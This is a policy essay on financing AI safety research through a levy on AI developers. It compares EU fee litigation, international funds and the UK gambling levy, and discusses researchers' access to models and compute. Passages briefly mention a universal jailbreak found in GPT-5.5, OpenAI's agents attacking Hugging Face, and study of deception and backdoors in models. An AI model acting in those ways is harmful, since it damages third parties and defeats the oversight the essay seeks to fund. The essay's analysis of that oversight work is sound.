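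The companies didn't get their money back. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and worried that an immediate refund could leave the Commission without the means to supervise anyone. It kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrected the fault, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. According to TechEconomy, a Commission spokesperson said the ruling required only "a purely formal correction".

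The correction has been slow. Before the ruling, the Commission had said it would propose a change to the fee rules by the end of June 2025, according to Newman's *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (2025). It appealed in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* records for Meta's case. While an appeal is pending, the judgment is not final and the 12 months do not begin. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that the Commission had still not adopted a delegated act on counting users, and nothing is known to have replaced the annulled method.

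Once it had found the procedural fault, the court did not rule on TikTok's objections to using group profit for the cap and to shifting unpaid amounts to other companies. Both issues matter more for an AI levy than the choice of legal act does. New suits raise at least the first again. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that actions by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, a pornographic video service, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 30 March, and that they challenge the use of group-wide profit and the way users are counted. The Commission's report adds Zalando, a German clothing retailer, to these companies and lists eleven pending cases over fees for three successive years, including the two appeals.

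Stripchat's separate dispute over its designation shows how much can depend on how users are counted. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company reported about 31 million after removing visitors who looked at one page and left. The Commission thought that its figures already excluded most such visitors and arrived at about 62 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could reject the company's adjustment if it gave sufficient reasons.

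A legislature creating a research levy could avoid the fault that lost the 2023 cases by writing the method of measurement into the statute or into rules made by the required procedure. It could not prevent every lawsuit, but the EU's experience supports making companies pay before their challenges are decided, because three years of litigation have not interrupted the income.

### What the EU formula would collect from AI developers

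The fee system now covers an AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Erkul Dayanc, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*, 2026). *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) puts ChatGPT's EU users at 159 million, more than three times the threshold for designation.

OpenAI is nevertheless unlikely to pay anything soon. For fee purposes, designation starts four months after the Commission notifies the company. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, ChatGPT would count for one day of 2026, and OpenAI would owe 1/365 of a full year's share. If OpenAI made a loss in the previous year, its cap and its fee are both zero, even though it will have more users than many of the services that pay for its supervision.

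Basing the levy on user numbers would also work badly for AI developers, even without a cap. A company that sells mainly to other businesses may have few direct users, while millions of people use its model through other companies' software. Anthropic, which depends on a few large customers, might owe much less than a consumer chatbot company with lower sales.

If a levy on the main American developers used the EU cap, the technology groups would pay all of it. Alphabet's profit in 2024 was about $100 billion and Meta's about $62 billion, so their caps would be about $50 million and $31 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing as long as they made losses. xAI's bill would depend on whether SpaceX as a whole made a profit, because the EU counts the group's consolidated result.

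A levy meant to raise $100 million could therefore collect only $81 million before every company reached the cap. The EU rule requires the Commission to keep reallocating the shortfall until none remains, which is possible only while some company is below the cap. If a levy covered only specialist developers and all of them lost money, no company could take even the first reallocation.

A cap based on revenue would work better. At 0.05 percent of revenue, the combined cap for OpenAI and Anthropic would be $54 million a year if their revenue continued at its third-quarter 2026 pace. The cap would still protect small developers from large bills, but a company could no longer reduce its bill to zero by spending heavily on training.

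### American retaliation

A country outside the United States that charges AI developers should expect the US government to react. The best guide is how it has treated digital services taxes, which several countries introduced because large technology companies earned a great deal from their residents while paying little local income tax. These taxes usually take a small percentage of the revenue a company earns from local users. France's began at 3 percent and Britain's at 2 percent, and both apply only to corporate groups with high worldwide revenue.

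Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The US Trade Representative used it to investigate France's tax in 2019 and those of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain by early 2021. It found that each tax discriminated against American companies, and it also objected that the taxes fell on revenue instead of income. It approved tariffs but suspended them during negotiations on a worldwide tax agreement.

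President Trump told the Trade Representative in February 2025 to consider reopening the investigations. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax, which Canada's budget office had expected to raise about C$7 billion over five years. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. India had dropped its charge on online advertising a few months earlier. But Britain kept its tax in the trade deal it made with Washington in May 2025.

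The dispute has also spread from taxes to regulation. In December 2025 the Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's treatment of American ones, and named the AI developer Mistral as a possible target. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to join X's court challenge to a €120 million DSA fine in support of the company, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. An assistant attorney general accused the Commission of trying to control "American engines of innovation and economic growth".

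Earmarking a levy for safety research would probably not protect it from American findings like those against digital services taxes. Those findings concerned who paid the taxes and what they were charged on, not how governments spent the money. A European levy with New York's threshold of 10^26 operations might apply almost only to American companies, and like the digital services taxes, it would probably be charged on revenue.

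The levy's design could weaken the case against it. The EU's AI Act already presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and a levy that used this lower threshold would be more likely to include European developers. A cost-recovery fee would be easier to defend than an open-ended percentage, since the government could show what the money bought. A budget of $50 million is also far smaller than Canada's expected receipts. But a government that wants a trade dispute can start one over a small charge, and the fine on X was not large either.

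The United States would react much less strongly if it had a levy of its own. It would then find it hard to call the principle unreasonable, and American developers would want a credit for what they paid abroad. A levy would also raise the most money in the United States. Other governments therefore depend on American legislation for a levy that is both large and safe from retaliation.

### Collecting without a world tax authority

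An international fund would avoid the need for many separate levies, but no international body can tax a company directly. Four attempts to raise money from global industries have had very different results.

One working example is the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2011. National laboratories send flu viruses to a WHO network, and companies use them to make vaccines, drugs and tests. Companies that use the network together contribute half its running costs each year. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' total became $28 million a year from 2012. The contribution is therefore a cost-recovery fee, which the companies share according to their flu-related sales.

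Companies also contribute in kind under the framework. A vaccine or antiviral maker that wants samples of viruses with pandemic potential signs a contract accepting at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10 percent of its vaccine production in a pandemic to WHO, or reserve the same share for sale at affordable prices. A comparable contract for AI could require model access.

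WHO cannot tax companies, but its network has samples that they need. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts bind the companies that sign them. The framework's weakness is that the yearly sum has changed little. It was still $28 million a decade after payments began, and inflation had by then removed more than a fifth of its value.

The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention, asks for more money but has much less power to collect it. It asks companies that profit from digital records of genetic sequences, such as drug and cosmetics makers, to pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The request applies to companies that exceed two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $50 million under the revenue option, more than the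 whole flu industry pays WHO each year.

But the governments that created the Cali Fund wrote that companies "should" contribute, and described the rates as indicative. The first contribution to become public was $1,000 from a small technology company. A company has little to lose by refusing, because anyone can download the sequences from open databases without paying. The fund controls nothing that these companies want, whereas WHO can require a company to sign a contract before it receives a virus sample.

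An international AI fund would start out closer to the Cali Fund, because developers don't need anything from an AI fund to train a model. Governments could make payment a condition of access to their markets, public computing centres or government contracts, but the power to compel payment would then belong to the governments, not the fund.

Governments do have such power over the shipping industry. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved a plan to charge ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. A ship's owner would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent, depending on how far the ship missed its targets. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries.

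Collection would have been fairly simple. Ships already carry certificates from the country where they are registered, and port inspectors can detain a ship without the right papers. Registering a ship in another country would do little to avoid the charge, because the ship would still have to enter ports. But the United States threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported the plan. In October 2025 the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, so no ship has paid the charge.

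An older shipping arrangement, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, did get past that stage. The funds compensate victims of tanker spills with money collected from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Member governments report how much each company received, and the funds invoice the companies. Treaties make the payments compulsory, so no world tax authority is needed. The United States never joined and has its own oil spill fund, but the system still works because tankers have to deliver their oil to a port in some country.

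Countries could build an AI levy in the same way, with each government reporting domestic sales to a common research fund, which would bill the developers. If the member countries accounted for 30 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, a 0.1 percent levy would raise about $32 million a year, based on the companies' revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little less than the Alignment Project's pool, but the money would come in every year and would not require American participation. The United States might still object, because nearly all the money would come from two American companies.

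## Model access and compute as part of the payment

A common fund could give safety researchers money without giving them access to the models they need to study. They could rent chips on the open market, as soybean researchers rent land. But only the developer can supply an unreleased model, the weights of a closed model (the internal values it learned in training), the records of how the company trained it, or a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not taught to refuse dangerous requests. Developers don't normally sell these things, so a larger grant would not help a researcher who needs them and cannot get permission.

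### Which research needs which access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher can send questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may let the researcher train the model further on her own data. White-box access gives her the weights and all internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

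| Research topic | Access it needs | Are cash and open-weight models enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and studies of how to regulate AI | None | Yes |
| Writing new tests for dangerous abilities | Black-box | Mostly |
| Methods for interpreting a model's internal activity | White-box | Yes for developing a method, no for applying it to a closed model |
| Measuring how much a new model could help an attacker | Helpful-only version, before release | No |
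| Checking a developer's safeguards | Final version with all its filters | Only after release |
| Finding out whether training rewarded deception | Training data and versions saved during training | Only for the few models whose developers publish these |
| Checking how a company supervises its own AI agents | Internal logs, code and interviews with staff | No |

A board with only cash to give could therefore support many researchers. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap had averaged about three months since 2023. That delay hardly matters to someone who will spend two years developing a way to interpret a model's internal activity, but it is a serious problem for someone testing for an ability that only the newest models have, because the public may have been using that ability for months before an open model has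 it.

Open weights also don't show what happened in another company's training runs. A researcher can use them to study how deception might arise in training, but not to find out whether it arose in OpenAI's latest run.

### What researchers lose without access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more access than most outsiders when it tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance. AISI needed the finished system and enough time to test it before the release, so a larger grant would not have helped.

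Three outside researchers also had little time to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two of the researchers were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The three first had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

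*Expanding External Access* cites earlier work that found black-box tests unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Testers in these studies can only ask the model questions, so they have to think of one that reveals the fault.

Access has made some findings critical of developers possible. METR (2026) had non-public material when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, and it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year. That is encouraging, but it is one company's choice about one evaluator, and an evaluator less secure in its position might still have softened its conclusions.

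In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Rivals can therefore open their systems to the same evaluator, which makes comparison possible.

These arrangements were all voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments (2025) lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* also describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary.

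### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since carried out their pledges quite differently.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Anthropic itself is paying for Accenture's work but said that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources", which is close to arguing for a levy that it would help pay.

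On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and to have no other significant business with a frontier developer. Accenture, which helps its clients use Anthropic's models, would have trouble meeting the second condition.

The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR and a three-tier system for evaluators in general, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR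 employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their terms at length.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can study | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
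| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended, for six weeks | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
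| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Most of the OpenAI evaluators have far less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

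Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack. Thezvi reports that the stated reason for the firings involved sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

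Even the best access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data under an arrangement that predated the embedded programme, and reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, and a research board would face it in almost any project on how developers train their models.

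### Who gives up compute

Compute differs from model access because researchers can buy it elsewhere, at least for work on open models. But the chips inside a frontier company are already in use, so giving safety researchers more of them means taking them from someone else. Gan modeled an 18-month period of very fast AI progress mainly to find out who should give up those chips.

In one example, a developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research (making models more capable), 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research but limits customers' total loss of service over the period to 11.5 percent of what they would have received. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from serving customers, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent, and the share serving customers falls to 35.2 percent.

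The regulator could take the compute from capability research instead. At that point, moving one percentage point of compute delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives, and Gan calculates that the move cuts 25 percent more risk than taking the same compute from customers. Customers also lose under this option, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free when it finishes.

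Which source reduces risk with less lost service therefore depends on how much compute customers will get afterwards. Gan puts the dividing line at 63.5 percent of the total. If customers' later share would be higher, they lose a lot from delay and it is better to take compute from them now, but if it would be lower, it is better to take it from capability research. When customers can use everything capability research frees, their share rises to 95 percent, and taking compute from them removes about a third more risk per unit of lost service. When they can use none of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and taking compute from capability research removes more.

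The result also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. Slowing that research is then cheaper, regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest it may be in this position, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.

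Gan's numbers depend on assumptions nobody has been able to test. He takes the risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that half of the initial safety learning needs no compute of its own. In his model, doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The model has one developer, whose rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on delay, and a regulator that can observe and enforce every use of compute. The dividing line also depends heavily on the assumed value of extra service to customers. It is 43 percent under one assumption and 240 percent under another, and at 240 percent capability research is always the cheaper source.

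The model is still useful for designing a levy because it shows that payments in cash and in compute can draw on different machines. A researcher with a cash grant buys tokens through the same service as everyone else. If chips are scarce, she displaces another customer, and capability research continues at full speed. A levy payable in compute could require the developer to take that compute from the machines it uses for training.

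### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team for this work with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the company had not kept the commitment. In August 2024 Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

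The wording had changed in the meantime. The original pledge covered a fixed stock of compute and one research problem, while "safety measures" could include filters on a product that customers already use. A fixed stock also becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as its capacity grows. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and 1,000 in 2027, 20 units would fall from a fifth of its compute to 2 percent. OpenAI is not known to have published accounts showing whether it met either version, and nobody outside the company had a right to check.

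Spending on compute for safety work is probably also rising relative to salaries. METR estimated that about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from using AI in its own research, though METR called that number very uncertain. Safety researchers can delegate work to AI agents too, as the Hugging Face investigators did. For a researcher who costs $400,000 a year, compute is 20 percent of the budget if she uses $100,000 of tokens, and 60 percent if she directs agents that use $600,000 of tokens. Greater use of agents would raise the field's absorptive capacity, since a board could spend more without finding more people. It would also send more of the levy back to the companies that paid it.

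### How cash returns to the payers

The amount that comes back is

levy × share spent on the payers' services × profit margin.

Suppose a levy raises $135 million and researchers spend 40 percent of it, or $54 million, on tokens and computing time from the developers. If the developers' margin on those sales is 50 percent, $27 million of the levy comes back to them as profit, so its net cost to them is $108 million.

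This isn't necessarily improper, since the researchers get the services they paid for, and land-owning farmers presumably rent a few fields to soybean researchers. But the developers don't get the money back in proportion to what they paid. A developer that contributed $30 million and made 80 percent of the sales would earn back $21.6 million, leaving a net cost of $8.4 million. A competitor that paid the same and sold nothing to researchers would bear the full $30 million. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to want grants for research on their own models, and a board that depended on their advice might not notice the bias.

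The calculation also assumes the developers have spare chips. Anthropic says demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply. If a researcher's purchase only displaces another customer's at the same price, the developer earns no extra profit.

### Paying in kind

A levy could avoid the margin by collecting some compute directly. METR already works partly this way. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

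An obligation set as a fixed number of chip-hours would soon become trivial, because Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that pace, an obligation that began at 1 percent of a company's compute would fall to a quarter of a percent within a year. The law could instead require a percentage of the compute the developer used in the previous quarter. It could also require chips as good as the ones the developer's own researchers use, because outside researchers might otherwise get old machines at inconvenient hours.

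The law must also set a value on the contribution, because every dollar of credit reduces the cash the developer owes. At a 50 percent margin, services with a list price of $54 million cost $27 million to provide. If the law credits list price, the developer settles $54 million of its levy with those services. If it credits cost, the developer has to supply $108 million of services at list price to settle the same amount. Cost is the better rule when the company has idle chips. When it has none, it also gives up a sale, and list price is closer to what it loses. A reasonable compromise would be to credit cost and let the board decide each year how much to take in compute and how much in cash. Companies would object to the rate, but they could not use the levy to dispose of capacity that nobody wanted.

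Access is much harder to value. Giving six people laptops and desks costs almost nothing, while a company might claim that the secrets they see are worth billions. If access earned credit, the board could not settle disputes over its value, and a developer could wipe out its cash payment by naming a high enough figure. The law should give no credit for access itself, and at most repay documented costs such as staff time and secure rooms.

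WHO's flu framework lets vaccine makers choose their in-kind commitments from a list. AI developers given the same choice would probably offer tokens for a released model, which cost them little and reveal nothing new. The research board should choose the projects, and the developer should be able to object only on security grounds, in writing and by a deadline.

Those grounds will sometimes be good, because a thief with a copy of the weights would have the whole product and could run it without any safeguards. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure "sandbox" environments, where researchers could run tests without taking the model away. Reuters' sources described two stricter measures that the companies had discussed: having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The first would discourage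 staff from talking frankly. The second would be hard to staff in a small field. Five developers with teams the size of METR's at Anthropic would need 30 evaluators, none of whom could compare two companies directly.

Researchers also need protection when they find something bad. METR's terms with Anthropic are a good starting point, because Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and METR can publicly question a redaction. A statute could add a referee with security clearance who reads the full evidence and decides whether each redaction is justified. The developer should not be able to end a project early or affect the researcher's next grant. Company employees who answer questions in good faith would need similar protection, or researchers would learn little from the interviews.

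Deciding what counts as safety research is harder. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will help debug models during training. This may well make them safer, but it also makes them better products, and thezvi compares it to contract work. If OpenAI could count it towards a levy, it would be paying the levy by buying something for itself. Gan's simulations suggest that this overlap matters. When a simulated regulator had to commit to a rule without knowing how safety research works, the resulting risk was usually within about a percentage point of the lowest it could have reached with full information. When safety work also sped up capability research, the gap was between 7 and 11 points.

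A board cannot inspect every project for side effects of this kind. A simpler rule would be to give credit only for compute that goes to projects the board has chosen, whose results other developers can read. A company would get no credit for its internal safety work, however good, but it also could not get credit by relabeling its ordinary engineering as safety work.

### A separate duty to give access

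A legislature could leave access out of the levy and make it a legal duty instead. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for large platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. She must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must publish the results free of charge.

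If the researcher qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a request, and the platform must comply. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days, but only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The platform gets no credit against its supervisory fee for providing access. The EU can fine companies that break the Act up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. It fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a related provision covers.

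Under an AI version, nobody would have to put a price on access, and a developer could not withdraw it because an evaluator had published something unwelcome. A company that owed no levy, perhaps because it had no sales, would still have to give researchers access to its models. A public body would choose the researchers instead of the company, which is what critics of the embedded programmes most want.

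But the EU rule covers data, and a regulator probably could not use it to demand a model's weights or a place for researchers inside the company. Removing names can also make platform data much less sensitive, whereas weights cannot be anonymised. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since it lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, appoint independent experts and demand access to source code. However, the Commission uses that power for supervision, and researchers cannot invoke it to pursue their own questions.

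A duty of access also provides no funding. A university team with permission to study a frontier model would still need salaries, secure equipment and perhaps several hundred thousand dollars of compute, so the best-funded applicants would get most of the benefit. A cash levy could cover those costs. The two laws would work best if a single application covered both the grant and access, so that researchers who won a grant did not wait months to learn whether they could study the model.

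## Whether a levy would replace voluntary spending

A levy adds to safety research only if developers do not cut their existing spending by the same amount. Economists call such a cut crowding out. Its size would depend mostly on why developers were spending the money.

### When the total stays the same

Peter Warr showed in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed more generally in 1986, that a compulsory payment may achieve nothing if the donor cares only about the total. Suppose a company gives $30 million a year to outside researchers because it wants $30 million of research done. A government then charges it $20 million for the same research. The company cuts its gift to $10 million, the total is still $30 million, and the company is no worse off. If the levy is $50 million, the gift can fall only to zero, so the total rises by $20 million. For such a donor,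 the addition is

levy − previous gift,

or nothing if the gift was larger than the levy.

Charging a free-rider may not increase research spending either. Suppose a second developer gives nothing voluntarily and must pay a $10 million levy. If the first company funds research until the next dollar returns it only a dollar, it will stop when total spending reaches $30 million, whoever pays. It therefore cuts its own gift to $20 million, so the levy shares the cost more fairly but funds no additional research. Bergstrom and his colleagues found that households cut their giving by less, because they feel richer when someone else shares a cost and give back part of what they save. A company that already funds every project worth its cost has no reason to do so.

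All of this assumes that the levy funds the same research as the voluntary spending. Levy-funded projects chosen mainly to help outsiders would not be close substitutes for research a company was funding for its own benefit.

James Andreoni made a different objection in 1990. Donors also value the act of giving, he argued, and get no "warm glow" from a tax. For a company, the nearest equivalent is public credit. If it cuts its gift by a fraction d of each levy dollar, the total rises by

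levy × (1 − d)

until the gift runs out. With d = 0.4, a $20 million levy reduces a $30 million gift to $22 million, and the total rises to $42 million.

In a 2017 meta-analysis, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled estimates of how much government support displaces charitable giving. About two thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and the rest showed the opposite. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced gifts by 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it was associated with an increase of 6 cents. The difference may be partly because people in an experiment know exactly what the government has paid, while ordinary donors rarely notice a grant to a charity. A developer would certainly notice its levy bill, so the experiments may be the better guide on this point. But most of this research is about individuals, whereas a developer may also spend voluntarily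 to help sell its products or impress a regulator.

### Why developers spend money on safety

A levy would probably displace little internal safety spending, because developers would still have reasons to keep their own safety teams. These teams help with recruitment, since many researchers who worry about AI want an employer that lets them work on the problem, and paying a levy would not give them that opportunity. They also help with product quality. A developer that wants its agents to follow instructions has to test its own models, and published research by outsiders replaces only some of that work.

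A levy could also shrink developers' internal safety teams, because some of their researchers would leave if the board offered good salaries at universities and non-profits. A developer's safety budget might stay the same while it looked for replacements, but the field would have gained fewer researchers than the board was funding.

Outside grants depend more on reputation and regulation. Paying a tax does not improve a company's reputation, so a company that wants to look more responsible than its rivals would still have to do more than pay the levy. A company could instead cite the levy as a reason to refuse requests for donations. I expect the second response to be more common among companies that never gave much, but there is no direct evidence on developers.

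A company that funds research to show that no law is needed loses that reason to give when the law passes. Its voluntary spending could then fall by more than it pays in levy. For example, a company that gives $30 million a year to keep regulators away might stop giving altogether once it has to pay a $5 million levy. If it did, its research funding would fall from $30 million to $5 million a year.

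The developers' known outside grants for safety research are fairly small. OpenAI offered $10 million in December 2023 for work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and committed about $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project in February 2026. The developers' joint AI Safety Fund adds $12 million, part of it from philanthropists. Together these come to less than $30 million over about three years, or roughly $10 million a year. A levy of 0.1 percent on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $108 million a year. Even if all these grants disappeared, research would gain almost $100 million a year.

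Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with Accenture is much larger, averaging at least $200 million a year, about three times what Anthropic would owe under that levy. Anthropic could cover the whole levy by cutting this spending to $132 million a year, leaving its total spending unchanged. A cut would also be consistent with its stated wish for pooled or government funding. Whether the cut mattered would depend on whether the levy board also paid for evaluations.

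If a levy made safety research look well funded, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could spend less on it and more on health without any published budget showing the cut. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

### The British gambling levy

British gambling companies moved from voluntary contributions to a levy in April 2025. Their licences had required them to contribute something every year to research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm. According to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), the regulator could not set an amount, and many companies did not pay their fair share. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that funded other organisations' work.

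Gambling companies' donations to the charity GambleAware rose while ministers were warning that they would consider a compulsory levy if the industry did not give more, according to Racing Post's *Industry makes significant increase in donations to GambleAware*. The charity was then receiving less than the £10 million a year it needed. In 2020 the largest companies promised £100 million over four years, according to GambleAware's report on its own history (2026). They gave £22.5 million more than they had promised, according to industry figures in PoliticsHome. An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), argues that companies used this kind of funding to resist reform by supporting organisations that focused on the individual gambler instead of on addictive products.

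In the year to March 2024, GambleAware received £49.5 million in voluntary donations, 94 percent of it from four companies. The companies' four-year promise to donate then ended, while the government was already consulting on a levy. From July to September 2024, donations were £4.6 million, down from £6.1 million in the same months of 2023, according to GambleAware (2024). The government did not confirm the levy until that November, when it also told companies to keep giving at their current level until the levy began, but the companies did not do so.

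| Year to March | Voluntary donations to GambleAware | Statutory levy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £49.5 million | None |
| 2025 | £24.3 million | None |
| 2026 | Charity stopped taking industry donations | Just under £120 million |

The figure for 2025 comes from GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* and excludes £3.1 million that companies paid in settlements with the regulator. Donations had therefore fallen by half before the levy collected anything. The end of the four-year promise may explain some of the fall, but a company that knows a levy is coming also has a reason not to renew its promise. The charity spent almost £49 million that year on an income of less than £30 million, which was possible only because it had large reserves.

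The levy takes 1.1 percent of online companies' gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings) from the previous year, 0.5 percent from casinos and betting shops, and less from most others. Murray (2025), the arts minister, told Parliament that the levy had raised just under £120 million, more than the £90 million to £100 million the government had expected. Even if companies would otherwise have kept giving £49.5 million voluntarily, the levy added about £70 million.

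That result fits both Warr's theory and Andreoni's, since both predict a higher total when the levy is much larger than the gift. Donations in the year after the change cannot show which theory is right, because companies lost more than one reason to give. The Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* guidance ended the licence requirement on 31 March 2025 and warned companies that later gifts would not reduce their bills. GambleAware also stopped accepting the industry's money. GamCare, which runs the national helpline, still recorded £4.2 million in industry donations in the following year, down from £7.5 million, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026).

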